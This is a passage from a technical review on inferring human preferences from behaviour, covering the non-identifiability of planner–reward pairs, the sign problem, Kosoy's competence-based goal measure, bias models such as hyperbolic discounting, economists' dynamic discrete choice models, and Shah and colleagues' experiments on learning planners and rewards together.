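Armstrong's main answer relied on a bias function, which records how far the person falls short in each situation. He compared planner–reward pairs to two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture and a small blank image, and the other into the same picture and a large, detailed image. Unless the detailed image can be derived from the picture, the file containing it must be larger. The picture represents the policy, and the detailed image represents the bias function that a sensible pair determines. For a degenerate pair, the bias function is trivial, like the blank image.

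Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it should prove. If the sensible pair is the shortest program for the policy, someone who has the policy can recover the pair, including its bias function, with little further information, by going through all programs in order of length and keeping the first that reproduces the policy. Armstrong agreed that a simple route from the policy to the bias function might exist, but said that the claim needed support and that people's failure to find such a route was evidence against it. This evidence is weak, because people can't carry out the search through all programs, even though it is easy to describe. However, Kokotajlo gave no positive evidence that the search would end at the sensible pair.

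Two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs, so Armstrong was not much worried about them. He expected other pairs, almost as degenerate, to take their place, and thought that anyone who had excluded those too would by then have defined the sensible pair by hand. How much work that is depends on how much longer the sensible pair is than the shortest one. If it is 100 bits longer, up to roughly 2¹⁰⁰ other pairs can be shorter than it, and picking it out can take about 100 bits of information. Under Kokotajlo's hypothesis, no other pair is shorter. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, also considers an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of bias would supply most of the missing information.

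Armstrong and Kokotajlo ended up agreeing more than the title of Kokotajlo's reply suggests. Armstrong accepted that his argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has much stronger formal support than his argument that the sensible pair is complex. Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity is not enough, and objected only to the paper's reasons. He expected better theories of the brain to describe many interacting parts that don't divide cleanly into a planner and a reward function. People would then still have to argue about which parts an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

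Kokotajlo also gave a case in which simplicity seems to work. Someone professes to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective causes. One can explain away each of these facts separately, or suppose that the person mainly wants to *look* caring. The second explanation is shorter, and Kokotajlo was inclined to believe it. But the same reasoning would lead us to misjudge the student, because the false explanation of a few half days, "cares little about the paper", is shorter than the true one, "cares about the paper but underestimates how long it takes".

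### Getting the sign right

If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is exactly true, the sensible pair is shorter than every rival, including its negation. If the hypothesis is only approximately true, so that the sensible pair is a few bits longer than the shortest pair, the negation may be shorter than the sensible pair. By Proposition 8, their lengths differ by at most c bits. Since both predict the same behaviour, no observation changes their relative weight.

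Suppose that an assistant has narrowed the possibilities to these two. It gives weight w to the true reward function R and 1 − w to its opposite, so the expected reward is

wR + (1 − w)(−R) = (2w − 1)R.

If the sensible pair is two bits shorter than its negation, w is 0.8 and the assistant maximises 0.6R, which leads to the same actions as maximising R. If the sensible pair is two bits longer, w is 0.2 and the assistant maximises −0.6R, so it works against the person as effectively as it can.

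A difference of two bits can come down to notation. Economists usually describe what someone wants as a utility to maximise, while control engineers describe it as a cost to minimise. The engineers' version is shorter in a programming language with a built-in routine for minimising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the cost is the negation of the utility, and a machine that mistook it for a reward would try to maximise it. So the hypothesis could be exactly true in one reasonable language but narrowly false in another.

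Kokotajlo thought that this argument, too, proved too much. Any theory has a version with two cancelling reversals, and if simplicity could not distinguish the theory from that version, it would be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that simplicity works elsewhere, which shows that inferring preferences is different. For example, physicists could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative without changing any prediction. That choice of sign is harmless because nobody builds a machine to maximise whatever is labelled positive, but a machine built to maximise inferred human preferences would act differently if their sign were reversed.

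### Counting computing time

Kokotajlo thought that a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, might suit a finite mind better. He was partly worried about a kind of program that could be short but would take an enormous time to run. It would simulate a universe with simple laws until an inhabitant who had simulated our world wrote the person's policy in flaming letters, and the program would then read the policy off.

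The two measures in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix differ in how much they charge for time:

Kt = length + log(running time)

KT = length + running time.

With logarithms to base 2, a million steps add about 20 bits to Kt but a million to KT. Both measures would penalise the flaming letters, though Kt much more mildly. Neither excludes the indifferent pair. Kokotajlo's answer is again that the lowest-scoring program for the policy may be the sensible pair.

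Penalising computation time can also count against the sensible pair. A planner that looks ten steps ahead with two actions at each step may have to compare 1,024 plans, while a rule of thumb that gives the same choices needs almost no time. Under KT, the rule could be hundreds of bits longer than the planner and still score better. A speed prior therefore tends to favour descriptions of people as acting from habit. The sign problem also remains, because finding the lowest number takes as long as finding the highest.

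### Defining a goal by how well someone pursues it

Other researchers have looked for a definition of having a goal that would exclude the degenerate pairs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This assumes that predictive usefulness is the right test, but it cannot separate pairs that predict the same behaviour. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said he took Dennett's stance for a different purpose, to find out what people want in order to satisfy it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

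Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a definition that adds a substantive assumption about the agent. Her idea is that an agent has a goal if the goal is simple to state and the agent is unusually good at achieving it. *PreDCA*, an overview of her work by another writer, gives the formulas. For a policy π and a utility function U (which here plays the part of the reward function), they amount to

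g(U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π by U]

P(U) ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U)),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A policy that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has g = 10.

The assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want deals with the sign problem by excluding the negated pair. Behaviour and simplicity alone cannot exclude it. Most random policies never produce a paper, so a student who sometimes finishes one does far better than chance at finishing papers. If the student's goal were instead to avoid finishing papers, nearly every random policy would do at least as well as the student, and g would be close to zero.

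The definition excludes the greedy pair only if the person is competent enough. Suppose the student's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and we draw random policies from a simplicity prior. The goal "do exactly what the student does" then takes slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe, and about one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fully achieves it, so the goal's complexity and the rarity of achieving it, measured in bits, nearly cancel.

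| Candidate goal | K(U), in bits | g(U) | g(U) − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do exactly what the student does | 1,005 | 1,000 | −5 |
| Finish papers, if one random policy in 2¹⁰ does as well | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Finish papers, if one random policy in 2³⁰ does as well | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The contrived goal is 32 times as probable as the sensible one with the weaker performance, but the sensible goal is about 33,000 times as probable as the contrived one with the stronger performance. Kosoy's measure identifies the goals that people pursue effectively and is least reliable for goals they mostly fail to achieve.

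The measure can also treat a consistent error as a preference. In the original example, the student chooses half days, the worse option under the true reward function, so both available policies do at least as well and g = 0. Under a false reward function that values the paper at only 2, half days are the better option, so only one of the two policies does as well and g = 1. The measure therefore favours the false reward function by 2 to 1 after one paper, and by 1,024 to 1 after ten. It assumes competence instead of Boltzmann rationality, but the planning fallacy leads to the wrong reward function under either assumption.

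Contrary to Armstrong's view, Kosoy had hoped to prove that a sufficiently intelligent agent's behaviour determines its utility function closely enough for a helper to act on. She later wrote that her formal statement of this claim was probably false, though another version might hold. For agents of limited ability, she expected some ambiguity in the utility function and suggested resolving that ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously.

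Her full proposal examines the programs running in the world as well as outward behaviour. Infinitely many programs could produce what the user does, so the AI picks the one with the highest g(U) − K(U). It identifies the user by looking for an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing, is causally close to it, and has a g in the human range. Each criterion adds an assumption about whose goals count.

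*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal based on Kosoy's work, would apply a similar formula to an AI's internal model of its operator. It assumes that human utility functions are fairly simple and that people are good at optimising them. It acknowledges that the search might find chess programs, evolution or thermometers instead of the operator, and that people may score poorly by the utility functions they would endorse. It also says that the formula probably shouldn't give simplicity and competence equal weight, and suggests finding the right balance by testing on simpler agents whose utility functions are already known.

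## Choosing a model of how the person errs

Kosoy restricted the planner by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. The most common response to the theorem is to assume a more specific model of how people err, then look for the reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under that model. Some models have a single noise parameter and others describe particular biases in detail. Recent work has also tried weaker assumptions, such as that the person is learning or that their errors lose them only a limited amount of reward.

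### Boltzmann rationality

Suppose that someone who can have cake or salad every afternoon takes cake 73 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value:

β × (value of cake − value of salad) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

Many combinations satisfy this equation, including these three:

| β | Value of cake minus value of salad | What it says about the person |
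|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers cake and picks it fairly reliably |
| 2 | 0.5 | Prefers cake half as strongly but picks more reliably |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers salad but tends to pick the worse option |

Watching more afternoons gives a more precise estimate of the 73 percent, but still only determines the product. Assuming that β is positive rules out every explanation in which the person prefers salad, and nothing else in the formula fixes the sign. In a single choice like this one, the assumption means that people prefer whatever they choose more often.

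The size of the preference is still undetermined, which doesn't matter if an assistant only has to decide what to serve this person. But suppose a friend shares the meal and prefers salad by 0.7 on the same scale. If the person prefers cake by 1, cake is the better choice for the two of them, and if by 0.5, salad is. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, find the same ambiguity in competitive games, where an observer who doesn't know how reliably the players choose can't separate their reliability from the size of their rewards. They fix the scale with a normalisation and can then estimate both, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The normalisation gives a unique answer, but that answer may be wrong, because setting everyone's preference between cake and salad to a size of 1 assumes that everyone cares equally about the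 choice.

Cao and colleagues proved that Boltzmann rationality determines the reward function up to a constant when β is known and positive and the observations come from sufficiently different environments. The model fails when errors all go in the same direction, as in the student's case, or when the observer overlooks something that affects the choice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, warns that a learned reward function can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed will appear to dislike the bridge.

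### Modelling particular biases

One remedy is to put the missing beliefs and biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. The paper's model therefore keeps some Boltzmann noise but adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If the choice is 30 days away, they plan to wait for the larger sum, because $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

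Someone who discounts like this may or may not foresee the change of mind. Suppose the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive planner sets off for the café but stops at the doughnut shop. A sophisticated planner expects to give in and takes a longer route to avoid it. The observer doesn't know which kind of planner the person is, how strongly they discount, how noisy their choices are, what they believe or how much they value each restaurant. Evans and colleagues treat each combination of these as one hypothesis, start with equal probabilities within fixed ranges, and update by Bayes' rule.

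The conclusions are sensible, but the same walk usually has more than one explanation. A walk that heads for the café and ends in the doughnut shop suggests either a very noisy walker or a naive one. If the walker is naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. A walker who takes the longer way round could be trying to avoid temptation. If that route also passes a noodle shop that is closed today, they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

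The assumed bias can reverse the inferred preference. In one test, the walker bought doughnuts twice and took the long way to the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the walk to the café as noise. The model with hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent also thought the walker preferred the café, but the 7-point margin of error makes this hard to distinguish from an even split.

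People's explanations also depended on what they had been told. In another experiment, 120 people had seen the walker choose the café before and knew that the walker was familiar with the area. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned mistaken beliefs or a simple preference for one shop over another. Evans and colleagues used such judgements as the standard for their model, and list finding an alternative as a priority for future work.

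The model also assumes a definition of error. It treats the value of a meal before discounting as the real preference and the extra pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. An observer who thought people's real preferences are the ones they have at the moment of choice could describe the same walks with the same equations and conclude that the walker wanted the doughnut.

Even with that decision made and the bias known exactly, behaviour may not show what would be best for the person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of joining a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join.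 After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

A second person, added here for comparison, likes having a membership (reward 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). Before joining, they plan to join and go home, which is worth 1. After joining, exercising is worth −1. If both people are naive planners, the same differences in value drive their choices.

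| | Wants the benefits of exercise | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of joining over going home, before joining | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, after joining | −1 | −1 |
| The same advantage after joining, without discounting | 14 | −1 |

With β = 1, both people join 73 percent of the time and, after joining, exercise 27 percent of the time. Only the one who wants the benefits would be better off exercising. An observer who knew the discounting, the noise and the environment couldn't tell from this behaviour whom to encourage. Offering a membership card for a gym that doesn't exist would help distinguish them, since only the person who doesn't want the benefits of exercise would want the card. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a person's discounting is not exponential, IRL cannot usually recover enough of the reward function to identify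 the best policy. Exponential discounting, which shrinks rewards by the same factor at every step, is the only kind that never makes people reverse their plans merely because time has passed.

Attention is another source of systematic error. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, the person is a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road. Leaving out a parked car on the far side saves effort and changes nothing, whereas leaving out a car in the passing lane may cause a crash. In situation s, the driver uses a picture C with probability

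P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, C) − |C| + H(s, C)),

where V(s, C) is the reward that driving by this picture would really bring, |C| is the number of objects in it, and H(s, C) represents habits, such as a tendency to overlook ice. The driver then acts optimally for the world as pictured. To estimate the habits, the method adds up the probability of the observed driving over all the pictures the driver might have used, and finds the habits that make this total largest.

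Banerjee and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice where a car may slip sideways. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random habits and observed 125 drives by each. The method recovered habits concerning cones and ice well, but was less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car equals the reward for reaching the goal, so drivers have a strong reason to attend to parked cars whatever their habits, which makes those habits hard to infer from their driving. The researchers then used ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. With 80 drives by each of 215 simulated drivers, or about 12 minutes per driver, the method again recovered the habits reliably.

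They also fitted standard IRL to 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the IRL method the rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones and cars, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. The best fit was noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also kept mostly to one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. A poor fit can therefore reveal a wrong model, but it did so here only because the range of possible rewards was narrow. If the reward could depend in any way on the situation and the history of the drive, some reward function would fit perfectly, as the theorem implies.

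In this experiment, the method was given the true reward function and inferred the drivers' errors, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The drivers were simulated with the same model of attention that the method assumed, so the results don't show that real drivers think this way. If both the reward and the habits were unknown, a driver who crosses ice might be overlooking it or enjoying it. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together to future work.

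### Assuming only that the person is learning

Another option is to assume only that people improve with experience, without specifying particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone still finding out which films they like. The person sees how rewarding each choice was, while an observer sees only the choices and tries to infer the rewards.

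A no-regret learner's average regret per choice falls towards zero, though its total regret may keep growing. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that converge on the true rewards. The table gives the results for both. "Possible" means that some inference method has an average error that tends to zero.

| What the observer tries to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
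|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the rewards imply for a given β | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the observer can guess that the learner's latest choice has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. Acting on this guess means copying the learner's previous choice, so the observer's total regret is at most the learner's own plus 1, or plus the number of situations if the choice depends on the situation. The guessed reward function is almost that of the greedy pair, which gives 1 to whatever the person does. The guarantee holds because copying someone who eventually chooses well also eventually goes well, but the observer can meet it without learning much about what the person values.

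The proof that the full rewards cannot be inferred is equally short. Suppose someone orders the same one of four dishes every day. They have no regret if that dish is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all four are worth ¼. The observer sees the same orders in both cases, so every day, any guess about the rewards must be far off in at least one of them. The difference matters when the usual dish is unavailable, because the other three are worth nothing in the first case and as much as the usual dish in the second.

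A Boltzmann learner keeps choosing worse options now and then, and does so less often the worse they are. The observer can therefore read the rewards from the long-run frequencies. If p(a) is the share of occasions on which the learner chose a, the estimate is

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − the average of log p over all actions) + a constant.

For the person who takes cake 73 percent of the time, β = 1 gives a difference of about 1 between cake and salad, as before. Choices from the early period, when the learner still had mistaken ideas about the rewards, count for less and less. The bound on the error grows as the rarest choice gets rarer, so the guarantee is poor if the person almost never picks one of the options.

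The proven result already covers part of what the two conjectures in the table claim. An observer who knows every reward accurately can also pick a nearly best action, so the result implies some guarantee for the best action, at least where there is only one situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a sharper bound that doesn't depend on how rarely the person makes some choices.

These assumptions determine the sign of the reward function, because someone who learns to choose well by R will not also be choosing well by −R, unless they are indifferent. But the assumptions exclude people whose mistakes survive experience. The student loses 4 on every paper, so the average loss never shrinks and the student is not a no-regret learner. The Boltzmann learner also needs a known β and must eventually estimate every reward perfectly, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is unlike a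 person with limited abilities.

### Assuming a limit on the cost of errors

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require the person to improve. They observe several people, whom they call demonstrators, and assume that all of them share one true reward function. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared number ε_k, which is the most that their behaviour could fall short of the best. A reward function r remains possible only if, for every k,

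(best attainable total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ ε_k.

The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. Without a rule like this, a reward function could satisfy any limit by having very small values.

The student's case shows the effect of the limit. Suppose the paper is worth w, and keep the value of the free time at 2 to fix the scale. Half days are then worth less than full days by 0.9w − (2 + 0.3w) = 0.6w − 2.

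| Declared limit on the student's shortfall | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | w is at most 3.3 |
| 1 | w is at most 5 |
| 4 | w is at most 10 |

The true value of w, 10, remains possible only if the declared limit is at least 4. The student's behaviour is the same in every row, so the limit alone determines how much the student might care about the paper. A second demonstrator can narrow the range from below. If a classmate with the same reward function works full days and has a declared limit of 0, w must be at least 3.3. With a limit of 4 for the student, every remaining value makes full days the best choice, or tied for best at the lower end.

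Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their declared limit, on state–action pairs that nobody had tried. This condition is strict. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends half the time on new pairs, the new demonstrator's limit must be below 0.5/100 = 0.005. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller contribution may still shrink the set.

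Two further theorems concern how well the remaining reward functions agree with the truth. Kim and colleagues measure this by the largest amount by which the truly optimal behaviour falls short under any of them. According to one theorem, this gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d describes how a demonstrator, or a mixture of several, divides time among the state–action pairs, d* does the same for optimal behaviour, and ε is the declared limit (averaged, for a mixture). If some mixture differs from optimal behaviour by 0.1 and has a limit of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

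The other theorem does not require a nearly optimal demonstrator. Instead, for every reward function that misjudges the optimal behaviour by more than δ, there must be a demonstrator who rules it out. Under some correct reward function, this demonstrator's shortfall must already be within δ of the declared limit. Switching to the wrong reward function must then raise the optimal behaviour's total by more than it raises the demonstrator's, enough to push the demonstrator over the limit. If this holds for all such reward functions, the gap is at most δ. The declared limits therefore have to be close to the real shortfalls. A limit that is too low may exclude the true reward function, and a cautious one far above the real shortfall excludes very little.

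Even when the gap is zero, the observer cannot be sure of the reward function. A reward function that gives every action the same value passes every test, since no behaviour falls short under it. To choose among the remaining candidates, Kim and colleagues pick one under which the demonstrators outperform, by the largest possible margin, a baseline behaviour known or assumed to be worse. This is a further assumption about what the demonstrators want.

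They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal behaved as if it weren't there. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, so none was close to optimal. The table compares the method with maximum-entropy IRL, which uses the Boltzmann formula. It shows how far the behaviour that was optimal under the inferred reward function fell short, averaged over 20 random maps.

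| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, so when twenty people each miss 19 shortcuts, it infers that the shortcuts are not worth taking. A similar test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and the other four wrongly. The model trained with declared limits ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one in 70 percent of comparisons on average, rising from 64 percent with one demonstrator to 75 percent with five. The average with maximum entropy was 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

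In these tests, every portal or tool had at least one demonstrator who knew how to use it. Demonstrators who all underestimate how long papers take would not correct one another in the same way.

The theory takes the limits as given rather than inferring them from behaviour, and in the grid tests Kim and colleagues set them to 0.1 for everyone. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs on validation data. But this check requires an independent measure of success, such as a score or a person's verdict. If the only evidence is what people do, someone has to assume the limits, just as someone has to assume that β is positive.

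### Dynamic discrete choice in economics

Economists have faced the same problem since the 1980s in models of dynamic discrete choice, which infer preferences from sequences of choices such as when to replace a car. Like the economists' derivation of the Boltzmann formula, these models usually attribute surprising choices to hidden rewards instead of errors. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, this approach gives the same choice probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL, which treats the person as receiving a bonus for varying their choices. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart from records of situations and choices alone.

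They can still differ from an error model on how to help. Suppose cake is worth 1 and salad 0, β = 1, and an assistant could serve cake every day.

| Why the person takes salad 27 percent of the time | Average value of choosing freely | Average value of cake every day |
|---|---|---|
| By mistake | 0.73 | 1 |
| Because of moods that only they can observe | 1.31 | 1 |
| Because they like variety | 1.31 | 1 |

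The value 1.31 is log(e¹ + e⁰), the standard formula for the expected value of the best option when hidden moods follow the Gumbel distribution. The assistant raises the person's expected value by 0.27 if the salads are mistakes and lowers it by 0.31 if they are not.

Rawat and Rust review proofs that even if we assume a person chooses optimally, their choices alone cannot determine their rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. If someone goes to the dentist about half the time when a check-up is due, and going has a known disutility of 1 today, then the expected benefit must also be about 1. But this benefit is the product of the discount factor, the believed probability that the visit will prevent a toothache, and the value of preventing it.

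| Discount factor | Believed probability | Value of preventing a toothache |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Economists add restrictions until one answer remains. They often take the discount factor as known. For beliefs, they commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people believe the true probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data. An economist who assumed that the overconfident student knew the true odds would wrongly conclude that the paper was worth less than 3.3. Economists can also fix the reward and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They could then infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves, and they attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs.

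Even with beliefs and the discount factor known, one number per state remains undetermined. Economists usually supply it with an anchor action, whose reward they assume in every state. In a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, the anchor is to stop reading, which has a reward of zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a normalisation as selecting one representative from all the reward functions that produce the same choices. The representative need not be the true one. If stopping is worth 0, a reader who goes on 73 percent of the time gets about 1 from the next chapter. But if stopping is unpleasant and worth −1, because the reader hates not knowing the ending, the next chapter is worth about 0. Both accounts fit the same choices, but only by the first would the reader miss anything if the story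 had never been published. (This treats each chapter as a separate choice, to keep the numbers simple.)

Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do if conditions changed. Researchers have worked out which predictions are the same whichever anchor one picks. In field experiments, some of the models were fitted to a control group and correctly predicted how a treatment group would behave. This is good evidence that those models capture how people respond to the treatment, but weaker evidence about people's values, because accounts that differ on what people want may predict the same response.

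Rawat and Rust also question the assumption of optimal choice. They point out that if the program AlphaZero can beat every human at chess, people evidently do not play it optimally. Yet they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs.

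## Learning the person's errors from data

A researcher who chooses a model of human error in advance may choose the wrong one. The alternative is to learn the errors from data along with the rewards. In 2019, Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea. They knew from the theorem that behaviour alone would not be enough, so they looked for a small set of extra assumptions that might make the approach work.

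### Three assumptions

One assumption is that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Without it, a planner could produce sensible behaviour in one maze and an unrelated routine in the next. Requiring one fairly simple planner to explain behaviour in thousands of mazes rules out many such inconsistent planners. Shah and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong, because people often use task-specific rules of thumb.

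It still does not determine the sign of the reward function, as in Proposition 8. Someone who maximises R and one who minimises −R take the same paths through every maze, so watching more mazes would not distinguish them.

Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person's planner is close to optimal, which excludes the minimiser, or that the observer knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks. The second assumption also excludes the minimiser, because the observer sees the person walk towards squares known to be good.

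### Two algorithms

Each assumption leads to its own algorithm, but both algorithms represent the planner as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns the probability of each action in each square. The network imitates value iteration, a standard planning method that starts with a rough value for every square and repeatedly revises it using the rewards and values of neighbouring squares. The network's weights control these revisions, so training can make the planner short-sighted or overconfident. Training can change the weights, the rewards or both, in many small steps that each reduce the mismatch between predicted and observed actions.

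Algorithm 1 uses the tasks with known rewards:

1. On those tasks, hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.
2. On the other tasks, hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes a nearly optimal person:

1. Generate random mazes and rewards, compute the optimal behaviour, and train the network to reproduce it.
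2. Hold the weights fixed and infer a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the weights and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour better.

Algorithm 2 uses the assumption of near-optimality only to set the network's starting point. The last step does not force the network to stay close to rational planning, but small adjustments tend to leave it near where it started.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people. One planned optimally and five had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence about where a move would lead, or underconfidence about it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators. The demonstrators moved through random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Each algorithm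 received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers ran each test 10 times. They scored an inferred reward function by computing the best behaviour under it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that behaviour earned.

| Average share of the maximum reward (%) | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
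| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (rational start) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Algorithm 2 without the rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact optimal planner instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. The fixed assumptions did badly on the demonstrators they didn't suit. For the noisy overconfident demonstrator, for example, the network that assumed optimal choice earned 7 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 79 percent for Algorithm 1 and 86 percent for Algorithm 2.

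### Good predictions from a worthless reward function

Without the rational start, Algorithm 2 assumes only that the person plans in the same way everywhere. Its inferred rewards were almost worthless, but its predictions were the best of any method. Shah and colleagues tested the predictions by moving the walls while keeping the rewards the same. The next table gives the results for the optimal demonstrator.

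| Method | Share of the maximum reward (%) | Actions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal planner | 98.1 | 25.7 |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Algorithm 2 without the rational start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

(Several actions are often equally good, which keeps all the accuracies low.)

This result is expected from the theorem. The network and the rewards had adapted to each other, and together they could predict the demonstrator's behaviour in a changed maze. But the rewards only worked with that network, so an optimal planner using them went to the wrong places. Training had found a planner–reward pair that fitted the behaviour, and fitting the behaviour did not favour the pair containing the true rewards.

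The wrongly inferred reward was not just the true reward, R, with its sign reversed. Maximising −R would lead to the most harmful squares and a large negative score. If some runs had been reversed and others correct, their scores would have varied far more than the reported margin of 3.7 points. Excluding the negated pair would therefore not have been enough to prevent the error.

A researcher who chose among these four methods by predictive accuracy would pick the one with the worthless rewards. With real people, researchers can usually measure only the accuracy column.

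### Whether the network cost more than learning gained

Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of the planning network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. Their evidence was a test with an optimal demonstrator, in which an exact optimal planner earned 98.1 percent of the possible reward and a network with the same assumption earned 87.3 percent. Approximate planning therefore lowered the reward by about 11 percentage points in that case.

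Their full results do not support such a strong claim. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact optimal planner earned only 8.7 percent, while Algorithm 1 earned 91.4 percent. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, replacing the network with the exact planner gained 5 points, while Algorithm 1 beat the two fixed assumptions by 10 and 23 points. The claim holds for noise-free demonstrators, where the exact planner beat Algorithm 1 by 9 points, but an observer would need to know in advance that a person's choices contain no noise. The comparison also lacks an exact Boltzmann planner, which might have done better than both algorithms on the noisy demonstrators.

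Later work by Schwarzer and colleagues supports the narrower point that the planning network was a weakness. They reran the test without one, training an ordinary image-processing network on 5,000 policies with known rewards to turn a policy directly into a map of rewards. Over 30 trials, this matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve demonstrators and came close to the maximum score. The demonstrations evidently contained enough information, and Algorithm 1 lost some of it by learning a planner first and then working backwards through it.

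### Calibration on tasks with known rewards

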